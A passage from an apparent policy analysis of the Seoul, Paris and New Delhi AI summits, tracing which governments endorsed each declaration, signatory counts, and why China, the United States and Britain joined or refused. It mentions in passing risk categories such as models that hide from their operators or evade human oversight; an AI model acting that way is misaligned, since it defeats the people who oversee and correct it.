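Eight countries endorsed the statement without appearing on the list of participants. The summit's programme, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), suggests how this happened. It included a session for ministers with representatives of 30 countries taking part in the international scientific report. Those 30 were almost certainly the 28 Bletchley countries plus Mexico and New Zealand. Removing Brazil, China and Ireland leaves exactly the 27 countries in the Ministerial Statement. The hosts seem to have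 offered the statement to all 30 and listed those that agreed, whether or not they had sent anyone, which would mean that China could have joined.

Brazil's and Ireland's absences are harder to explain. Neither is on the attendance lists, so they may have paid less attention to a smaller summit. Ireland could have relied on the EU's endorsement, but the Netherlands, also an EU member, joined separately.

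The number 28 has probably caused some confusion. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 countries plus the EU, while the Ministerial Statement had 27 countries plus the EU, for a total of 28, so a reader could easily conclude that the same countries took part in both. CSIS writes that the leaders' session "convened the same governments as the first summit", which is true only of the small group that met on Bletchley's second day.

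According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement in Seoul, but China is not on the official lists. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported that China took part in the talks but did not join the agreement. The foundation may have been thinking of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing dangerous models.

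### What might explain China's absence

China's reason for not joining the Ministerial Statement appears to be undocumented. The UK government announced only that China had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to more engagement. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, lists the governments behind the leaders' declaration and mentions Zhipu, but leaves out the Ministerial Statement. The headline of Trivium China's *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024) implies that China deliberately stayed out, which may be right, but it doesn't explain why.

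The lack of an invitation is enough to explain why China did not join the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. A South Korean presidential official said in Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* that the hosts had discussed invitations "mainly among those who attended last year's summit". China had attended that summit, so the official presumably meant the leaders' meeting on its second day. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, says that China "refrained from signing" the declaration, but this wording is misleading because China had not been invited to the meeting.

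The invitation may have mattered for the Ministerial Statement too. The ministers present the statement as a way to implement the three priorities that leaders had discussed the day before. By signing, China would have endorsed a plan to carry out an agenda it had no part in setting, and Beijing had complained about "exclusive groups" only seven months earlier. The order at Bletchley suited China better, because all 28 countries agreed on the declaration before the small group met. China may also have been short of time. On 20 May, The Korea Times reported that Beijing had only "recently confirmed" that it would send an official to the ministers' session.

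China may also have disliked the politics of the Seoul texts, but that would explain its absence from the leaders' declaration better than its absence from the Ministerial Statement. The leaders call for governments to "protect and promote democratic values" and support the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative with a code of conduct for AI developers. China would probably not have endorsed either, but neither is in the Ministerial Statement. Ministers mention human rights twice, but the governments at Bletchley mentioned them too, in a text that China signed.

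China's preference for having the UN in charge explains a little more. The Ministerial Statement mentions the UN only through Resolution 1540 and the Sustainable Development Goals, and ministers give AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation on risk. However, the leaders expressed much more support for the UN in their own text, praising a General Assembly resolution on AI and talks on a Global Digital Compact. China also joined the Bletchley Declaration and, nine months after Seoul, the Paris statement, although neither was a UN text.

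China is unlikely to have stayed out because it disagreed about the dangers. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to stay under human control and for countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists. Those two points cover most of paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the ministers' statement, though in less precise language. China is also a party to both weapons conventions that the statement cites.

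Testing seems a more plausible reason. The sentence about external evaluations applies to frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", so it would affect China, which has several frontier developers, but not Rwanda or Chile, which have none. Ministers also plan to share test data and write testing guidelines through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". China was not part of the institutes' network, and Velasco and colleagues later warned that countries such as China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on it. Six months before Seoul, China had also stayed out of the testing proposal at Bletchley, in which governments accepted a role in outside testing, and its ministry declined to explain why.

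Two cases make a weak pattern, though, and the United States, which had more frontier developers than any other country, endorsed both texts. The Chinese delegation may have lacked the authority to agree, or it may have asked for a change that the drafters refused. There is no public drafting history to show whether China stayed out because of the more exact wording, or whether its absence made that wording possible.

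China did something similar in September 2024, at a separate summit in South Korea on military AI. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" there, but China was among some 30 that sent a representative and did not back the document, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). This shows that China was willing to attend a summit without endorsing its text, but it doesn't explain what China disliked about the statement in May.

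### What happened to the thresholds

The ministers planned to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit, about nine months later (paragraph W3). They also planned to define the capabilities that could make a frontier model's risks severe.

A threshold of this kind marks the point at which a model needs safeguards, not the point at which a developer has to stop, although Computer Weekly ran a headline about governments setting "red lines". The UK government also oversold the plan slightly when it announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Ministers don't say in W3 that the thresholds have to be shared, so different national proposals would have satisfied the text.

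Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work together on where risks become severe. The companies' work was better organised. Sixteen named developers had promised to publish safety frameworks containing thresholds before the Paris summit, but the ministers did not say which government or institute would write their proposals, or who would consider them.

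It is much less clear what governments then did. The first full edition of the scientific report came out in January 2025, in time for Paris, as the ministers had hoped. The report assessed the evidence on dangerous capabilities, which anyone drafting a threshold would need, but did not propose policy. Just before Paris, Velasco and colleagues published a memo listing the summit series' early achievements. They included the companies' commitments, the scientific report and the new safety institutes, but no thresholds from governments. Organisers of the previous summits had taken part in the workshop behind the memo, so Velasco and colleagues would probably have known of any joint proposal.

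The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not define severe risk. Governments may still have written proposals, since officials could have circulated drafts without publishing them, or one country could have put a proposal forward on its own. But if the 27 countries reached a common position, they did not get it into the next summit's declaration.

Some governments did have thresholds of another kind. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which lawmakers initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU passed the Act in March 2024, before the Seoul summit, so it cannot be a response to W3. Its threshold also measures computation, which is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent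 or can hide from its operators.

By the time the Paris summit opened in February 2025, the British ministers who had announced the plan were out of office, because Sunak had lost the July 2024 general election. Their successors had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models but had not introduced them. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the summit.

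## Why did the United States and the United Kingdom refuse the Paris statement in 2025?

Far more governments joined the Paris statement than any earlier summit declaration, but it contains much less about the dangers of AI. France and India co-chaired the summit in February 2025, and China was among the signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, although they had endorsed every joint text at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States gave no official reason on the day. One of the UK's two stated reasons was that the statement did too little about the challenge AI poses to national security.

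### What the governments agreed

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has six numbered paragraphs. The third lists six priorities, most of which come with some kind of action.

| Priority | Related action in the statement |
|---|---|
| Making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI, with nine founding countries |
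| Making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | More work on transparency and on risks to information integrity |
| Helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration | None |
| Using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets | A network of observatories to study the effects on jobs |
| Making AI sustainable for people and the planet | Shared knowledge about energy use, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency |
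| Reinforcing international cooperation on governance | A renewed commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI |

The platform was the most concrete of these. It seems to have become Current AI, a foundation in Paris with an initial €400 million. The French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a short guide to French AI diplomacy, lists the foundation among the summit's results.

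Almost all of the statement's discussion of risk is in its three-sentence fifth paragraph. The signatories first say that the economic and social benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments made there. Finally, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the statement's only use of the word "risks".

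The third sentence only just qualifies as a risk acknowledgement, by naming the danger of disinformation. Governments at Bletchley had already listed disinformation among several risks that frontier AI might make worse. The Paris signatories left out the others. They did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or the International AI Safety Report, although its first full edition had just come out.

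The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times (once in the name of the Bletchley summit), and the signatories put it first among the questions they want a "global reflection" to cover. So Laura Caroli isn't quite right when she writes, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". But the signatories don't explain what could go wrong.

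Commending an earlier summit is also easier than repeating what governments said there. A government that had never accepted that AI could cause catastrophe could still praise Bletchley for improving cooperation. China praised the Seoul summit, although it had joined neither text there.

China would have found much to like in the Paris statement. Xi's 2023 initiative had called for open-source AI, more help for developing countries and a leading role for the UN, and the statement includes all three to some extent. China also accepted language it might have been expected to resist. The signatories want AI to be "human rights based", and they acknowledge the G7's Hiroshima Process. The leaders at Seoul had supported that process, and China may still have objected to that stronger wording, but it evidently didn't mind a passing mention.

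### What changed in the last few days

Unusually, part of the drafting history is public. On 7 February, four days before France released the final text, the secretariat of the Council of the EU circulated a draft of the AI Action Summit statement to member states. The paragraph on trust and safety is identical in both versions, so the hosts did not cut warnings about risk in the last few days to win over the Americans. If the text ever contained such warnings, negotiators removed them before 7 February.

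The main change was to the paragraph on governance. In the draft, participants write that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. The map came from a group that had met for seven months before the summit and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, say they wanted to find points of consensus on subjects ranging from technical standards to safety frameworks. The French Foreign Ministry still counts the map among the summit's results, so the objection was presumably only to including it in the leaders' text.

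Britain later complained that the statement was vague about governance, and this change made it slightly vaguer. But one sentence about a map is unlikely to have affected Britain's decision.

The EU's member states had approved the text before the change. According to the Council of the European Union, voting opened on 5 February and needed two extensions, but every delegation had voted in favour by the next evening.

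### How many signed

The best-supported count of signatories is 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, because both official lists with that count also name the signatories. One is in the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted the other. All 27 EU members are listed individually and make up nearly half of the countries.

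The Élysée, the French president's office, also published an English version of the AI Action Summit statement with the same date but a longer list of signatories. Its 73 entries include 15 organisations, such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The list looks like an early draft, since it includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. With those two mistakes corrected, it has the same 58 countries as the shorter list.

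Press counts of the signatories vary. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives the correct figure of 58 countries. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60, which is right only if the EU and the African Union Commission count as countries. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, counts 60 national governments and adds those two bodies.

Counts above the 58 listed signatories may reflect governments that joined late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, citing the Élysée, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63, counting 61 countries and the two unions. By May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry counted 64 "countries and international organisations". That is the latest official French count,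 but the ministry names only six of the 64, so the figure can't replace the list of 58.

Four other Bletchley countries are also missing from the list, but nearly all of the attention went to Britain and the United States.

### Washington's refusal

The United States "did not immediately explain" why it had not signed, according to Reuters, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give reasons. The best evidence of its reasons is therefore a speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office.

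In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance says that his subject is AI opportunity and that he will leave AI safety to the earlier conference named after it. He makes four points:

- The United States will keep its lead in AI and wants to be other countries' partner of choice.
- Too much regulation could kill the industry as it is taking off.
- AI must be free of ideological bias and of censorship.
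- AI should make workers more productive and not replace them.

Vance doesn't mention the statement when he makes these points, so they can only suggest what his government disliked about it. Some parts of the statement clearly didn't fit with what he said. The signatories name only one risk, to information integrity, and Vance criticised the EU for "policing so-called misinformation". They use "inclusive" repeatedly and mention gender equality and the diversity of the AI ecosystem, while Vance complained about "downright ahistorical social agendas" in AI. They also want to reduce AI's environmental impact, whereas Vance accused friendly countries of driving reliable power off their grids when the industry needed it.

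Other parts of the statement should have been acceptable to the United States. Vance also wanted AI to help workers, and his warning against letting "massive players" dominate the industry is close to the statement's priority on market concentration. He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he didn't oppose international rules altogether.

China's involvement may also have counted against the statement. Without naming China, Vance warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and gave subsidised exports of security cameras and 5G equipment as examples. But he was talking about buying technology, which is quite different from endorsing a document. The United States had also signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, though under the previous president.

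The more specific accounts all rely on unnamed sources. CSIS writes that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the statement's focus on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* says Washington had "reportedly raised concerns" about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Neither says who first reported the objections. The objections fit the speech well, so they are probably correct, but a journalist who had heard the speech could have guessed most of them. If the United States did object to "inclusive" and "sustainable", France kept both words, which appear in the titles of the draft and the final text.

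### London's refusal

During the talks, Downing Street said only that it signed initiatives that were in the national interest and that it had "worked with the French throughout this process". It then said that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a summary of an early BBC report, but Downing Street didn't say which parts.

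By late afternoon the UK government had given reporters a fuller explanation. A spokesman said the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), he also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". He denied that Britain was following Washington: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest".

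British government spokespeople are usually unnamed, but they speak officially, so these reasons carry more weight than the anonymous reports about the United States. The minister for gambling and heritage gave the same two reasons in almost the same words in a letter to Lord Effingham on 24 July, after a question in the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Her letter added no detail to what the spokesman had said five months earlier.

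| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Washington disliked the language on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment | Press and think-tank reports without a named source |
| Washington opposed heavy regulation of AI | Vance, on the record, but not as a reason for refusing the statement |
| London wanted more clarity on governance and more on national security | Official spokespeople in February, a named minister in July |
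| London followed Washington | Inference from the circumstances; Downing Street denied it |

Britain was right that the Paris statement contained little on national security. The statement was limited to civil uses of AI, but that can't fully explain the gap, because ministers at Seoul had worked under the same limit and still discussed chemical and biological weapons.

Britain's complaint about governance is also accurate, but the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain signed at its own summit, was just as vague about what governments would do. The Paris signatories at least name two UN projects that they want to start, although they don't say how either would work.

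Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Both official reasons concern things missing from the text. A government that wants a stronger declaration can usually sign the weak one and ask for more next time, as many do. By "opportunity", the spokesman may have meant that Britain thought something in the text would hold back growth, but he didn't elaborate.

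### Did Britain follow the United States?

Several things made people suspect that Britain was following the United States. The two governments refused on the same day. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with his administration while also moving closer to the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

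But Britain's stated reasons were almost the opposite of those journalists attributed to the United States. Britain said the statement had too little on governance and security, while the United States reportedly thought it had too much on multilateralism and the environment. Britain also signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. A government simply copying the American position would have had good reason to avoid the sustainability agreement.

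British officials described those agreements only by subject. The one on sustainability may have been the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched with two UN agencies and which had 14 countries among its partners by May.

A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change supports the government's claim that security was a priority, though the new name would also have suited the US government.

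It seems most likely that Britain had genuine complaints about the text but would have signed anyway if the United States had. The complaints were fairly minor, and the Press Association noted that refusing could look like a snub to President Macron. Being the only major ally to refuse would have been much more awkward than refusing alongside the Americans. However, no official has said anything like this in public, and Downing Street's denial was unambiguous.

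### Criticism of the refusals and of the text

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) and to the BBC that Britain risked damaging its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. Full Fact works on information integrity, so it had more reason than most to value the Paris statement. The damage looks smaller given that Britain's reputation came mainly from its work on frontier risks, which the Paris text doesn't cover. But a country that started the summits and then rejected the third one's main text was bound to lose influence over the series.

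Many people who worry about AI risk had the opposite complaint. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the statement vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, and unnamed European officials were considering asking for an end to the summits.

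The official programme had a similar emphasis. CSIS reports that many of the companies that made the Seoul commitments had complied with them, but none presented its safety framework at the event. They used the stage to show off products. Discussion of loss of control mostly took place at side events, where Bengio was a constant presence.

The French Foreign Ministry says in its guide that France sought to widen the summit's agenda beyond risks, and it lists trustworthy AI as one of five themes. The ministry argues that the statement let developed and emerging countries unite around a shared vision. Macron defended regulation at the summit, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources claims in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that the statement builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

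The ministry also says in the guide that countries need an ambitious international approach to trust in AI, covering everything from "the most extreme risks" (in translation) to harms already visible, such as deepfakes and fraud. So France was willing to mention extreme risks in its own name three months after leaving them out of the joint text.

The size of the Paris summit probably did less to weaken the statement's language on risk than France's wish to talk about something else, or objections from governments that had changed their minds since 2023. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 participants at Bletchley, and CSIS says this made consensus much harder. But most of the signatories had accepted stronger language before. Of the 58 countries on the list, 23 had joined the Bletchley Declaration themselves, and another 21 had backed it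 through the EU. Of the other 14, Mexico had endorsed the more exact warnings at Seoul. A sentence recalling the danger of catastrophic harm would have been new to only 13 countries, including Norway, Monaco and the Vatican, which are unlikely to have fought hard against it.

### What the two governments turned down

The Paris statement was mainly about inclusion, sustainability and governance, so refusing to sign it did not amount to refusing to acknowledge that AI is dangerous. Neither government withdrew its endorsement of the Bletchley or Seoul texts, which contain far stronger warnings. Britain's stated objection implies that it wanted more in the text about danger, at least on national security.

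The American case is less clear. Vance's remarks about misinformation suggest that Washington might have objected to the sentence on information integrity. If so, it rejected the only risk acknowledgement in the statement, but the objection would reflect a dispute with Europe over online speech. It wouldn't show what the administration thought about biological weapons or models that evade human control, because signing the statement didn't require a position on either.

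Vance's speech is better evidence of how the US government viewed AI risk than its refusal to sign. He said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The danger he took seriously was that hostile governments would acquire "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", and he wanted to keep American technology away from them. With those views, the administration might well have refused a text like Bletchley's in February 2025 if France had offered one. It did endorse the next summit's declaration a year later.

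## What did the United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorse at New Delhi in 2026?

The United States and the United Kingdom again endorsed the same text as China in the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which more governments joined than any earlier summit declaration. Governments could agree on it partly because it contains so little about danger. Unlike the texts agreed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, it doesn't name anything harmful that AI might do or make worse.

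### Seven pillars and a lot of taking note

India organised the summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras, and the declaration has a short section on each. In each section of the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories generally explain why the subject matters, then recognise or "take note of" something voluntary.

| Pillar | What the signatories recognised or noted |
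|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A Global AI Impact Commons, for repeating successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | A Trusted AI Commons, which collects tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | An International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
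| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adopting AI |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for resilient and efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

In diplomatic texts, taking note of something means recording that it exists without necessarily supporting it. The signatories do this six times. They don't promise money, staff or computing power for any of the seven pillars, and they set no dates.

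The declaration mentions national sovereignty only in its preamble, where the participants promise to build a shared understanding of how to make AI useful to people everywhere, "while respecting national sovereignty". The governments at Bletchley had also wanted a shared understanding, but of the risks. The charter on AI resources has a similar reservation about "respecting national laws".

### Does it acknowledge any danger?

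The signatories come closest to acknowledging risk in the section on secure and trusted AI, where they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This falls short of a risk acknowledgement because they don't identify a danger or say whose security they mean. They might mean the theft of a model, criminals using one to attack a hospital, or a model doing damage by itself.

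The same section begins with the phrase most newspapers quoted, "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which the signatories consider necessary for public trust and for getting the most out of the technology. A government could accept this statement of principle while believing that the main risk of AI is that people don't trust it enough to use it.

The passage on "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" perhaps comes closer to acknowledging a risk. The signatories describe the problem in mild terms and treat it as a reason to build more efficient systems. The declaration doesn't contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

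Some early press accounts could give a different impression. Khaleej Times, in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), reported that the declaration "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks" and gave misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens as examples, but none of these is in the text. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists "ethical safeguards and transparency" among the declaration's ambitions, but the text mentions neither ethics nor transparency.

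By February 2026, the summit texts had lost most of what governments had once agreed to say about danger:

| Subject | Last joint summit text to include it |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Cybersecurity as a particular concern at the frontier | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 |
| Models that evade human oversight | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 |
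| External evaluation of frontier models | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 |
| Risks to information integrity | Paris statement, 2025 |

The signatories didn't refer to any of this, but they didn't withdraw it either. Unlike the governments at Paris, they didn't mention the earlier summits. They also left out the International AI Safety Report, although its second edition had come out about two weeks before and Bengio presented it in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

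### A late release, but not a late rewrite

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. According to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that day that there was "huge consensus" and that "We are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories. He wouldn't describe the contents. The text was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). It was published that evening.

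Vaishnaw's explanation for the delay is probably true, although delays like this usually make people suspect a fight over wording. The secretariat of the Council of the EU sent member states a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. The declaration India published differs from it only in corrections to grammar and spelling and in the names of the signatories. The covering note describes the draft as "revised", so any real argument about risk must have happened earlier.

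### Who is on the list

The official list now has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Several lower counts appear in news reports, and most were correct when written.

On the Friday, Vaishnaw spoke of more than 70 signatories. By Saturday morning there were 80, including the United States and the United Kingdom, according to government sources cited in Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026). India announced 88 signatories when it released the text that evening, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported 89 signatories just after midnight on 23 February. A day later, IANS's *91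 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the release.

Bangladesh was probably the 89th endorser, since it already appears in the Belgrade embassy's shorter copy of the list. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, and Colombia, which IANS doesn't name, was presumably the last to endorse.

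The official list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Russia had joined neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts. All 27 EU members joined individually. Twelve African states endorsed the declaration, up from three at Bletchley, as did 13 states from Latin America and the Caribbean, up from two. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not this one. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, is also absent from the list.

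### Why Washington could sign this one

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. His speech on the Friday gave little sign that the United States was about to join a multilateral declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) says, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complains that "safety and speculative risks" distract governments from concrete opportunities, and that the UN's new dialogue on AI governance maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". He also advises other countries against international efforts that are "purely symbolic".

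Kratsios doesn't mention the declaration, so the US reasons for endorsing it have to be inferred from the text and the circumstances. The text contains no requests or requirements for the United States. Brookings argues that the references to voluntary and non-binding frameworks made it acceptable to Washington, which may be open to such cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. That seems right, but Kratsios's remark that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are necessary, which Brookings also cites, is weak evidence for it because he was talking about how to win the American public's trust, not about international rules.

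The Paris statement was also non-binding, so this can't be the whole explanation. The New Delhi text also dropped the vocabulary that Washington had reportedly disliked at Paris. The words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity" and "environment" don't appear, and neither does any mention of the UN. India kept some of the underlying ideas in different terms, such as "democratizing" resources and "social empowerment". The New Delhi text has no equivalent of the Paris sentence on information integrity, which was at odds with Vance's complaints about the policing of misinformation.

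Instead, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation". They also want AI to spread quickly, and Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck". Even the phrase about national sovereignty fits his position. In his speech, he said "real AI sovereignty" means that each country makes its own rules and builds its own systems on the best technology available, which he says is American.

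India's position also helps explain the American endorsement, because refusing the host's declaration would have been awkward in the same week that India became a new partner. The American delegation included under secretaries of state and commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Kratsios used his speech to announce several programmes to help other countries buy American AI. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure semiconductor supply chains. ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, notes that these arrangements help build technology networks less dependent on China.

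The United States also got a text much closer to its own views. On the Friday it signed a statement with India rejecting the "paralysis of fear", as IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports. According to NDTV, the statement calls failure to lead in AI, rather than the technology's rapid advance, the greatest risk to democratic societies. Washington later promoted a version for more countries. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the signatories say they want an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity". In June 2026 US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that 35 nations had signed it, according to South Asian Herald (2026).

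### Britain and China

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaints a year earlier that the Paris statement was unclear on governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text is vaguer on governance, since it doesn't name the UN projects that the Paris signatories supported. Britain may have liked the section with "secure" in its title, but that section doesn't contain the words "national security" or specify the threat. Britain would have refused again if it had applied its Paris standard, and the most obvious difference is that the United States signed this time.

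China's endorsement is easier to explain, because support for open-source AI and wider access to computing had been part of Xi's initiative since 2023. Beijing would probably have preferred a mention of the UN, though. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, who spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and that may be true of Chinese companies and visitors.

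According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (2026), Chen said that AI brings opportunities but also "risks and challenges that must be navigated together". He said more about risk in that one general sentence than the delegations did in the joint text. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. So China had some part in the drafting, though the institute doesn't say what Liang recommended or whether India accepted it.

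### How people judged it

People who work on AI risk were mostly disappointed by the official outcome. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this made it into the outcome.

The promises companies made at the summit had changed in the same direction. At Seoul, developers had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the testing as a way to make AI work better for "diverse populations". This testing is useful, but it checks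 whether a model understands a language such as Tamil and does not cover severe risks such as helping somebody make a pathogen.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more generous. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential", because the most important thing was to have any at all, and he hoped that countries would turn them into binding law. Khaleej Times connects his remark to the declaration, while Nolan connects a very similar one to the companies' commitments. Nolan's account makes more sense, since the declaration contains almost nothing that countries could turn into law.

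Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, drew the opposite conclusion from the wide support. She called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said the American endorsement showed it to be "AI-industry approved". The endorsement alone doesn't prove this, since industry may accept a text simply because it says so little. But her argument explains why a long list of endorsers didn't impress the critics.

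The Indian government judged the declaration largely by how many signed it. In remarks reported by Deccan Herald, Vaishnaw compared the total with the 60 or so signatories at Paris and called the summit "a grand success on many fronts". India also argued that the promise of AI "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and it opened the summit to some 300,000 people so that more could hear from leading figures in the field. Still, the declaration left out risk, a subject on which India had recently been outspoken. At Paris, Prime Minister Modi had called for "governance and standards" to manage risks, according to The Wire.

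For many developing countries, being left out of AI is itself a danger. Brookings attributes the move away from safety to a widespread fear that economic and regulatory barriers, or systems that don't fit local needs, will exclude much of the world from AI. This is the think tank's interpretation rather than the governments' own words, but it fits the list of endorsers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly writes that the summit prioritised questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between two countries.

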